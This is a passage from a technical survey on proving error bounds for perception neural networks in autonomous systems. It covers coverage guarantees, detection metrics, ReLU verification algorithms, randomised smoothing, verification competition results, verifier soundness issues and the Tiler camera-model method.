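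Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring the same probability in every state:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(s,e) \le \varepsilon(s) \mid s\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } s.$$

An error bound can instead hold at each fixed state, with only the conditions random. If the state varies continuously, no method can usefully guarantee such a bound without assumptions about the distribution, because its intervals would need infinite expected length, as Barber and colleagues explain. A finite test set misses almost all states, and the errors could be much larger at any of the missed ones.

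A more modest aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of all cases. Marginal coverage of 99.5% is enough, because failures in more than 5% of such a group would make up more than 0.5% of all cases. But a 99.5% bound can be much wider than a 95% bound, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method does substantially better. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several weaker guarantees that statisticians have pursued since. Engineers can also choose a few groups in advance, such as night and fog, and test each separately.

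The test data are random too, and an unlucky test set produces a bound that is too small. Marginal coverage is an average over possible test sets, but an engineer who calibrates a system once before deploying it has only one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) therefore requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ with confidence $1-\beta$ over the choice of test set. By its formula, this takes more than $\ln(1/\beta)/(2\alpha^2)$ samples. With both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 5%, that is 600 samples, and lowering $\alpha$ to 1% raises it to about 15,000.

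### Bounds on a whole run

A bound on an error sequence covers all $n$ frames of a run at once:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(s_t,e_t) \le \varepsilon(s_t) \text{ for all } t = 1,\dots,n\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

At 20 frames per second, a 12-second run has 240 frames. If a bound holds in 95% of frames, independently of one another, it holds in all 240 with probability $0.95^{240}$, or about 0.0000045. Clustered failures would affect fewer runs. If the bound fails only in fog and the fog lasts for entire runs, 95% of runs have no failures. The per-frame rate alone does not determine which case applies.

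The union bound avoids the question. Whatever the correlations, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual frames. A 99% guarantee for the run therefore needs a per-frame failure rate of at most $0.01/240$, or about 0.00004. To show this rate with 95% confidence from a test without any failures, the number of samples $m$ must satisfy

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.01}{240}\right)^m \le 0.05,$$

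which gives about 72,000. An hour of driving produces that many frames, but the samples have to be independent, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. (The calibration formula in the previous section would require more than 800 million samples at this rate, because it is very loose for rare failures.)

It is often better to treat each run, rather than each frame, as one sample, because errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) records only the largest error in each run and calibrates a bound on it. If the bound is fixed in advance, 299 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it holds in at least 99% of runs. Those runs contain 71,760 frames, almost the same number as before.

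The guarantee is still an average over runs, so the bound could fail every time the car starts from one particular state. The calibration runs must also resemble the later ones. A new controller steers the car into different states, so engineers would have to calibrate the bound again.

A sequence bound can be used directly in a reachability proof. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, compute reachable sets assuming the error never exceeds its bound. The system can leave these sets only after the error exceeds the bound, so if the bound holds throughout a run with 95% probability, the system stays inside the sets with at least that probability.

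Error bounds that vary by region of the state space divide the permitted 5% failure probability among regions instead of time steps. An equal split gives each of seven regions 0.7%, whereas each step of a 90-step run would get about 0.06%. On Mountain Car, the widths of the best reachable sets computed with regional bounds added up to 21% less than with the best time-varying bounds, though the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

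### Which bounds imply which

A worst-case bound implies conditional coverage of the same size, which implies marginal coverage. A worst-case bound also implies the sequence bound for any run that stays within the operating domain. A sequence bound implies at least the same coverage in each frame of the run. The reverse implications do not hold, although the union bound gives a weaker sequence bound from per-frame coverage.

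| Bound | What it promises | What it assumes | Proofs that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean error at most $\mu$ | Test data represent later use | Proofs about average cost |
| Uniform | Error at most $\varepsilon$ in every case | A camera model, or a limit on how fast errors change | Reachable and invariant sets, for runs of any length |
| State-dependent | Error at most $\varepsilon(s)$ in state $s$ | As for uniform | The same, with smaller sets but more cases |
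| Set-valued | Estimate inside $M(s)$ | As for uniform | The same, and it can treat over- and underestimates differently |
| Marginal coverage | Error within the bound in a share $1-\alpha$ of cases | Test and later cases come from the same source | Claims about one random frame, or a short run through the union bound |
| Conditional coverage | The same share in every state | Smooth errors, or a few groups fixed in advance | Probabilistic models that assign an error rate to each state |
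| Sequence | All errors in a run within the bound, with probability $1-\alpha$ | Sample runs with the same controller and conditions | Reachable sets for runs of that length, with the same probability |

### Measures for detection

The error $\rho$ is defined only if the network has detected the obstacle. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, one for each object it finds, so it can miss an object or report one that does not exist. To score the detector, a program matches the predicted boxes to the true ones. A common criterion is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Recall is the share of true objects that have a matching box, and precision is the share of predicted boxes that match an object.

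A detector that reports only high-confidence detections usually has higher precision and lower recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the nuScenes Detection Score, which gives half its weight to average precision and half to the accuracy of the matched boxes.

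These scores have the same weakness as average error. *EPSM* (2025) warns that systems with high precision and recall may still make mistakes that lead to severe accidents. Plain recall counts a missed car on the far side of a car park as heavily as one directly ahead. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore separates safe from unsafe misses and counts only visible objects that affect the vehicle's plan.

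Box overlap also ignores the direction of an error. If the car ahead is 4 metres long and the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far away, the two boxes share 3 metres of a combined 5, so the overlap is 0.6. A box 1 metre too near scores the same, but only the far one makes the vehicle brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that is highest when the predicted box covers the object as seen from the vehicle and is no farther away than the object. In simulated driving, a measure that includes this score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score and 0.699 for mean average precision. The comparison comes from the measure's designers, and even a strong correlation only helps to rank detectors, without limiting how often any of them will cause a crash.

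Missed and false detections can also have different consequences. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) studied an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft. A false detection there causes only an unnecessary manoeuvre, while a miss can lead to a collision. A miss is most dangerous when there is just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft. If a collision is already inevitable, detection makes no difference. They trained the detector with more images of the critical situations and an extra penalty for risky errors, and near mid-air collisions in simulation fell by 37%. False detections would carry more weight on a motorway, where braking for a nonexistent obstacle can cause a rear-end collision.

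Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score detections by their influence on the vehicle's planner, which avoids setting such weights by hand. People agreed with these scores significantly more often than with existing ones. The scores depend on the planner, so a detector that does well with one planner may do badly with another.

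To use a detector in a safety proof, we have to turn these measures into a bound for each state. For example, $M(s)$ could contain every list of boxes in which each visible object within 60 metres has a box whose near side is at most 0.5 m too far away. Both a missed object and a bad distance estimate would then violate the bound. Recall averages over all objects in the test set, so it corresponds to marginal coverage. A proof about braking needs the miss rate at each distance, because a detector with 99% recall may still miss objects mostly at the distances where the car has to start braking.

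## Bounding a network's output over a set of images

To prove a worst-case error bound, a verifier has to bound the network's output over a set of images at once. In the simplest kind of set, each pixel varies independently within its own range.

Many image networks alternate between weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bounds on a single weighted sum are easy to compute. ReLU makes the network's output hard to bound, because it follows one formula below zero and another above, and a network can contain hundreds of thousands of ReLU units.

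### How a verifier computes the limits

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network's output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

At least one of the two terms is always zero, so $y$ is the absolute difference between the pixels, $|x_1 - x_2|$, and its maximum is 0.2. Nobody can simplify a real network this way, so a verifier has to work through the formula.

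Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a range through the network one step at a time. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. After ReLU each lies between 0 and 0.2, so their sum lies between 0 and 0.4. This upper limit is valid but twice the true maximum, because the calculation ignores that the two terms cannot both be 0.2. In a deep network the overestimate usually grows from layer to layer.

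Linear relaxation keeps track of how the terms depend on each other. If the input $a$ of a ReLU unit ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the output lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With $l = -0.2$ and $u = 0.2$, the upper line is $0.5a + 0.1$. Substituting it for both units gives

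$$y \;\le\; 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x_2 - x_1) + 0.1 \;=\; 0.2.$$

The pixels cancel, and the limit equals the true maximum. CROWN, a 2018 method, uses the same approach in deep networks. It works back from the output, replacing the ReLU units with lines layer by layer, until the limit is a weighted sum of pixels. A later version, α-CROWN, also searches for the best slopes $\alpha$ of the lower lines. In the example, equal slopes for both units give the true lower limit of 0, whereas slopes of 1 and 0 give −0.2.

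Linear relaxation is not always exact. Suppose the network has two more units, which add $|x_1 + x_2 - 1|$ to the output. The maximum is still 0.2, because the pixels cannot be as far apart as possible and both as bright as possible at the same time. But the relaxation bounds each of the two terms separately at 0.2, so its bound on the output is 0.4.

Exact methods avoid this by deciding for each unit whether its input is positive. One of them writes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A unit with input $a$ and output $r$ gets a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

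$$r \ge 0, \quad r \ge a, \quad r \le u\,b, \quad r \le a - l\,(1 - b).$$

The constraints force $r = a$ if $b = 1$ and $r = 0$ if $b = 0$. The two-unit example has four combinations of on and off units. When only the first unit is on, $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 0.2. When only the second is on, $y$ is also at most 0.2. The other two combinations require $x_1 = x_2$, so $y = 0$.

A satisfiability solver turns the same choices into logical statements. To prove that $y$ stays below 0.21, it searches for pixels with $y \ge 0.21$. It first assumes $x_1 > x_2$, finds that $y$ is then at most 0.2, and records that this assumption contradicts $y \ge 0.21$. The opposite assumption fails in the same way, so no such pixels exist. In a large network, one recorded contradiction can rule out many combinations that the solver has not tried.

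Branch and bound first computes a limit by linear relaxation, which takes little computation. If the limit is too high, the method splits the problem in two, for example into $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 \le x_2$, and computes a limit for each half. In the two-unit example, $y$ equals $x_1 - x_2$ in the first half and $x_2 - x_1$ in the second, so no relaxation is needed and both limits are 0.2. The four-unit example also needs a split on the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Where $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ are both positive, for instance, $y = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 0.2.

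| Method | Upper limit with two units | Upper limit with four units |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mixed-integer program or satisfiability solving | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Branch and bound | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A verifier can also split the pixel ranges. Halving both ranges in the two-unit example gives four boxes, and interval propagation finds a limit of 0.2 in each. Splitting works well for networks with a few inputs, but an image has too many pixels for it.

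Splitting on units can produce $2^k$ cases when the signs of $k$ units are undecided, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. To build the SAT ReLU test set, Edoardo Manino turned random logic puzzles into small ReLU networks, each of which can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle, which computer scientists doubt is possible.

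Results from an annual contest between verifiers show the benefit of splitting (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound. Another entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. Of 3,373 problems in the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 safe and SuperSimple 544. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, of which α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and SuperSimple 1,007.

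### Stability around a labelled image

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which means that the output hardly changes when the pixels change slightly. The verifier starts from an image $z_0$ and considers every image $z$ that differs from it by at most $\delta$ in each pixel. For a distance estimate, the requirement is

$$|p(z) - p(z_0)| \le r \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|z - z_0\|_\infty \le \delta.$$

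For a classifier, the label must stay the same. Researchers like this property because it requires no model of the camera.

A stable answer can be wrong. A network that outputs 30 m for every image is perfectly stable. To see what else a proof of accuracy needs, suppose the camera recorded $z_0$ in state $s_0$ and could record $z$ in state $s$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|p(z) - h^*(s)| \;\le\; |p(z) - p(z_0)| + |p(z_0) - h^*(s_0)| + |h^*(s_0) - h^*(s)|.$$

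The robustness proof bounds the change in the output, and the label on $z_0$ gives the error on that image. The last term is the difference between the true distances for the two images. Bounding this difference requires a model of the camera to determine which states could have produced $z$. In dense fog, the difference may be several metres.

Robustness proofs for every labelled image do not cover the images between them. Typical values of $\delta$ in the competition are between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full brightness range. If the car ahead moves from 20 m to 19.5 m, its outline shifts slightly, and a pixel that showed a dark tyre may now show bright road, a change of perhaps 100/255. Proofs around labelled images at 20 m and 19 m would then not cover the image at 19.5 m.

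The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object after a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm along one axis or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The images measure 32 by 56 pixels, and the set for each case contains every image whose pixels stay within the ranges that the movement produces. The α,β-CROWN tool proved 93 of the 100 cases safe and found counterexamples in six. A proof for a 0.01 mm movement in either direction covers 0.02 mm of travel, so covering one metre in a straight line would take 50,000 such proofs, even in the same room under the same light.

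### Detectors, segmentation and keypoints

An object detector has a more complicated output than a classifier, so its robustness is harder to define. The competition includes a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector. It takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in total. Each box has a position, a confidence score and class scores. The robustness property holds if, for every permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a threshold. The 72 problems have an average time limit of five minutes.

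This rules out a missed object on the images tested, but not extra boxes around objects that do not exist. It also does not limit how far away the box may place the object, which matters most for braking. A verifier can add a requirement on position if it computes ranges for the edges of the box. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 4 m along the road, and the verifier proves that each end of the predicted box is within 0.2 m of the true end. The overlap, which is the shared length divided by the combined length, is then at least 0.9. Dividing the smallest possible shared length (3.6 m) by the largest possible combined length (4.4 m) gives a looser limit of 0.82, because those two extremes cannot occur together. *Verification for Object Detection – IBP IoU* (Noémie Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compute the tighter limit.

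A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel, so a verifier has to check thousands or millions of outputs for one image. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues, 2021) measured the share of pixels whose class provably stays the same, using small images of handwritten digits. The method is part of a verifier called NNV, which also offers conformal prediction for larger networks, though this gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Like other averages, the share of stable pixels can hide important failures, because the few unstable pixels may be the ones that show a pedestrian.

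Keypoint detectors locate fixed points on an object, such as the wing tips of an aircraft, and another program calculates the object's position and orientation from them. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane. The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and takes 64-by-64-pixel colour images. It produces a heatmap for each keypoint, and the brightest pixel is the estimated location.

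Earlier methods gave each keypoint its own permitted range. This is stricter than necessary, because the calculated position depends on the combined effect of all the errors. For example, if two errors may add up to at most 2 pixels, separate ranges can guarantee this by allowing each error up to 1 pixel, but they then reject an acceptable case in which one error is 2 pixels and the other is zero. Luo and Liu instead limit the errors jointly. They compute an over-approximation of the possible heatmaps and use a mixed-integer program to search it for heatmaps that break the joint limit. If the program has no solution, the limit holds for every possible heatmap. The full program has about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, but removing those for pixels that can never be the brightest often leaves only about 50.

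Luo and Liu pasted people and vehicles onto photographs of the airport, which was more realistic than making small changes to every pixel. Each set contained an original image, one to four altered versions, and all weighted averages of these images. The set therefore included a half-transparent person standing where one was pasted, but not the same person a step to the left. The full tolerance was 10 degrees of rotation about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three directions.

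| Pasted objects | Altered images in the set | Tolerance | Verified jointly | Verified separately | Passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the aeroplane | 1 | full | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Beside the aeroplane | 1 | half | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Beside the aeroplane | 1 | one tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Overlapping the aeroplane | 4 | full | 51.6% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Overlapping the aeroplane | 4 | one tenth | 1.9% | 0% | 67.9% |

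The joint method does far better, but at one tenth of the tolerance, most images that pass the tests remain unproven. Luo and Liu attribute this gap to the over-approximation of the heatmaps. The percentages exclude images on which the network fails without any pasted object. At one tenth of the tolerance, 97 of the 200 original images qualified, so the 10.3% in the table represents 10 images. The verified shares were similar for changes in brightness, but those sets allowed changes of only one or two steps out of 255.

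The limits are measured from the labelled positions of the keypoints, so these proofs establish accuracy as well as stability within each set of images. However, Luo and Liu derive the keypoint limits from the position tolerance by a linear approximation, so their soundness proof covers the keypoints but not the aeroplane's position.

### Verifying only the last layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues (2020) verify only the last few layers of the network. The early layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last few layers turn the features into the output. Cheng and colleagues run the training images through the early layers and record the range of each feature and of the difference between neighbouring features. A verifier then analyses the last layers for every list of features within these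 ranges. While the vehicle is driving, a monitor raises an alarm if the features of a new image fall outside the ranges.

Suppose the estimated distance in metres is $30 + 5f_1 - 5f_2$, and both features were between 0 and 1 in training. The estimate then lies between 25 and 35 m. If the features also never differed by more than 0.2, the estimate lies between 29 and 31 m. The calculation takes almost no time, however large the early layers are. The bounds hold for every image that triggers no alarm.

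But the proof doesn't connect the output to the scene. If a car is 15 m away and its image produces features within the recorded ranges, the network outputs about 30 m and the monitor raises no alarm. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to recognise a property of the scene from the same features, such as a sharp right bend in the road. The verifier can then check that the main network never directs the car far to the left when the additional network detects such a bend. They applied the method to an Audi network that computes the next point for the car to steer towards. The additional network can also be wrong, so the result depends on its error rate, which they have to estimate from labelled images.

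Wider feature ranges cause fewer alarms but weaken the proof. A monitor that records the training ranges exactly may stop the car for harmless images absent from the training data.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives robustness guarantees for networks that are too large for the methods above. It needs only the outputs of the network, not its weights. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. If the most frequent label has a probability of at least $q > 0.5$ under this noise, it remains the most frequent for every image within a Euclidean distance of

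$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the two clouds overlap, and the label's probability cannot drop far.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. The radius is a Euclidean distance, so it depends on the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. A change of 0.58 is large in one pixel, but spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical colour image, it alters each value by less than half a brightness step out of 255. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct label for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5.

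Nobody knows $q$ exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from samples. The experiments used 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$. More noise would increase the radius but also make the images harder to recognise. The 0.1% is the chance of a sampling error and is unrelated to how often fog or glare occurs.

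For a distance, the program can return the median of the estimates on the noisy copies. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues introduced this version in 2020 for object detectors. If the image changes by at most $\delta$ in Euclidean distance, the new median lies between two percentiles of the old estimates:

$$\Phi(-\delta/\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(\delta/\sigma).$$

With $\delta = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If they are 19.4 m and 20.7 m, the smoothed estimate stays between those values for every image within $\delta$ of the original.

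Segmentation needs an extra precaution because the network classifies every pixel in an image. A street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels requires about 2.1 million classifications, so a 0.1% chance of error per pixel could produce about 2,100 wrong certificates. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Marc Fischer and colleagues (2021) correct for the number of tests and give no answer for pixels whose class varies too much under noise.

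The guarantee holds for the smoothed network, not the original one. A car would have to run the network many times per frame, up to 100,000 times for the strongest certificates, which is infeasible at 20 frames per second. Like the other robustness proofs, this one does not establish that the network is accurate.

### Current scale

The 2026 competition had 13 entries and 3,618 problems in 30 groups, 24 of them in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. An older set of 186 problems about aircraft collision warnings shows how much faster verifiers have become. The networks have 300 ReLU units and five inputs. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every problem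 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The winner settled 94% of the main track, but this is a poor guide to the share of real networks that it could verify. Almost a third of the problems come from a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. Benchmark designers also choose problems near the limit of current tools and shrink networks to fit. For example, the competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and $\delta$ is 1/255. Their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the image, so the limits on their output are looser than for plain ReLU layers, a problem that comes up again in the braking benchmark. VGG16, an image classifier, is much larger, with 138 million parameters, but it contributes only 18 problems, and in some of them only a single pixel changes.

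Special training makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved correct and stable | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
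| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The proved share for Kaulen's network, in the first row, is 1.45 percentage points (145 images) below the 67.49% cap that Zhang and Sun derived from Bayes error. The verifier ran out of time on 658 images, and if the network is correct and stable on more than 145 of them, the cap is wrong. The wider network classifies more unaltered images correctly but has a lower proved share. The verifier timed out on enough of its images to explain the difference.

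### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and can contain bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 entries received penalties for incorrect results. The newcomer Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These penalties cover both false "safe" verdicts and invalid counterexamples, but only a false "safe" verdict invalidates a guarantee. Agate's developer reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so many of its penalties are probably for invalid counterexamples.

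False "safe" verdicts are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems. The α,β-CROWN team therefore built SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find. In the 2025 version, every problem had a counterexample, so any "safe" verdict indicated a bug. The 2026 version also includes problems without a planted counterexample. On its 60 problems, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one.

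The competition's scoring has a related weakness in that it counts a "safe" verdict as correct unless someone produces a counterexample. SobolBox samples the output and reports "safe" if the sampled range looks harmless, a method its developer calls unsound. In a group of 21 problems about generated images, the two leading tools proved eight safe and refuted twelve, leaving one open. SobolBox received credit for nine "safe" verdicts and penalties for two wrong answers. The ninth credit was probably for the open problem.

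Rounding can invalidate a proof even if the software has no bugs. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) used such differences to construct images that a network misclassified, although a verifier had proved the network robust around those images.

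Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to meet the conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that answered "safe". The judges run one fixed version of the network software, and its results are also rounded, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. A car with a different processor could get a different answer on a borderline image.

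A few tools address rounding directly. PyRAT, which came third, has bounds that its developers claim remain valid under rounding on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof with every "safe" verdict. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof, so engineers would no longer have to trust the verifier.

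## Error proofs with a geometric model of the camera

A geometric model of the camera shows which true distances could have produced an image, which a robustness proof does not. If a scene, such as painted lines on a flat road, is simple enough to describe with equations, a program can calculate which images the camera could record from a given set of positions. A verifier can then bound the network's error on all of those images at once.

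### How Tiler works

Yang and Rinard call their algorithm Tiler. It divides the permitted states into small tiles $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that together cover all of them. For each tile $S_i$ it then takes four steps:

1. It finds limits on the true value, so that $l_i \le h^*(s) \le u_i$ for every state $s$ in the tile.
2. It uses the camera formula to compute a range for each pixel. Together the ranges form a box $B_i$ that contains every image the camera could record from the tile.
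3. It runs a verifier to find limits on the network's output over the box, so that $l'_i \le p(z) \le u'_i$ for every image $z$ in $B_i$.
4. It compares the two pairs of limits. The error on the tile is at most

$$e_i = \max(u'_i - l_i,\ u_i - l'_i).$$

Suppose the true distances in a tile lie in [10, 10.5] and the verifier finds that the outputs lie in [9.8, 10.9]. The network can overestimate by at most 10.9 − 10 = 0.9 and underestimate by at most 10.5 − 9.8 = 0.7, so the bound for the tile is 0.9.

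This formula pairs the highest output with the lowest true value, even if no single state produces both. A perfect network would output values from 10 to 10.5 on this tile, and its error bound would still be 0.5. Smaller tiles reduce this overestimate.

The bound $e_i$ is valid for any image $z$ and any state $s$ that could have produced it. The state lies in some tile $S_i$, so $h^*(s)$ is between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The image lies in that tile's box, so $p(z)$ is between $l'_i$ and $u'_i$. The two values therefore differ by at most $e_i$.

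The argument depends on four conditions:

- Every image the camera could record belongs to at least one tile.
- For each true value compatible with an image, some tile contains the image and has that value within its limits.
- Each box contains every image from its tile.
- The verifier's limits hold for every image in the box.

The first two conditions hold if the tiles cover all the permitted states. The third requires a correct formula for the camera. The fourth can fail because of rounding errors, which Jia and Rinard exploited.

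The largest $e_i$ is a uniform error bound, and the separate values form a state-dependent one. Tiler also bounds the error for a single image by the largest $e_i$ among the boxes that contain it. It must use the largest because several tiles may be able to produce the same image. The foggy image from the earlier example would lie in the boxes of two tiles that are far apart, one for each distance.

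### The road scene

Yang and Rinard obtained the bound of 12.66 mentioned earlier by applying Tiler to a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset from the middle of a straight road and its viewing angle. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units of roughly 5 cm each, or up to about 2 metres to either side, and the angle ranges from −60 to 60 degrees. The camera is 1 metre above the road. The scene consists of a flat grey road, a centreline, two brighter side lines and a black sky. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, in greyscale. The network has two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units, and was trained on 130,000 simulated images.

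Each pixel shows the brightness of the point where a straight line from the camera through that pixel meets the scene. For pixels in the upper half this is always the sky. For the others, let $u$ and $v$ be the pixel's distances to the right of and below the centre of the image, measured in focal lengths. With offset $\delta$, angle $\theta$ and a camera height of 20 units, the matrices in the paper place the visible point at a sideways position of

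$$x = \delta + \frac{20}{v}\,(u\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

The brightness of the road depends only on $x$, so Tiler can compute a pixel's brightness range on a tile from just the smallest and largest $x$. Each occurs at a corner of the tile or where the line of sight runs straight across the road. Tiler then looks up the darkest and brightest points between these two values.

The tiles measured 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. In the row of pixels just below the horizon, $v$ is 0.08, so a turn of 0.1 degrees moves the visible point by about 0.44 units, and the change in offset adds another 0.1. If the pixel lies on the edge of a side line, its brightness can vary by about 48 steps out of 255. In the bottom row, where $v$ is 2.48, it can vary by only about 10 steps within the same tile. Pixels that show only sky or plain road do not vary. A box can therefore be much wider in a few pixels than the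 usual robustness tests allow, while most of the image stays fixed.

This grid has 960,000 tiles. Tiler solved 3.84 million mixed-integer programs to find the smallest and largest output for each of the two estimates on every tile. That took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or just over half a second of processor time per program.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved error bound for all states | 12.66 (15.8% of the range) | 7.13° (5.9%) |
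| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 (11.4%) | 4.08° (3.4%) |
| Gap between bound and sampled error, in 99% of the state space | below 1.41 | below 1.9° |

The global bound for the offset is about 63 cm, which is too much for a car that must stay in a lane 2.5 metres wide. But in 99% of the state space the bound is below 2.65 units, or about 13 cm. A controller that uses the separate bounds needs a large margin only in the remaining 1%. Most of the large bounds occur where the network actually makes large errors, so a better verifier would not remove them.

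Yang and Rinard attribute the gap between the bounds and the sampled errors to the width of the tile and the extra images in the box. Here the width can add at most 0.1, so most of a gap of 1.41 must come from the extra images (or from errors that the sampling missed). When the camera moves sideways, both edges of a painted line shift together in the image. The box gives each pixel its own range, so it also contains images in which only one edge has moved or the line has a ragged edge. The verifier has to allow for these images even though no camera in this scene could record them.

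Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds, but among sizes from 0.05 to 0.8, the total solving time was lowest at about 0.2. Smaller sizes took longer because there were more tiles, and larger sizes took longer because each program was harder to solve when the verifier could settle the signs of fewer ReLU units in advance. The later version of the paper adds adaptive tiling, which starts with large tiles and splits only those that fail the requirement or exceed the time limit. Yang and Rinard report that this gives a better trade-off between tightness and time than any fixed size.

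### Noisy sensors and unexpected images

The later version also covers a sensor with random noise. A network classifies a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle from the readings of a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The lidar is 30 to 60 units from the sign, at up to 45 degrees to either side, and sends out 32 by 32 beams. A tile passes if the verifier proves that the correct shape gets the highest score for every measurement in the tile's box.

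The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, so no finite box contains every possible measurement. Yang and Rinard extend each beam's range by five standard deviations on both sides. For any state, all 1,024 readings then lie inside the box with a probability above 99.9%. Labelled data alone cannot usefully guarantee this conditional coverage, but Yang and Rinard can because they assume the exact noise distribution is known.

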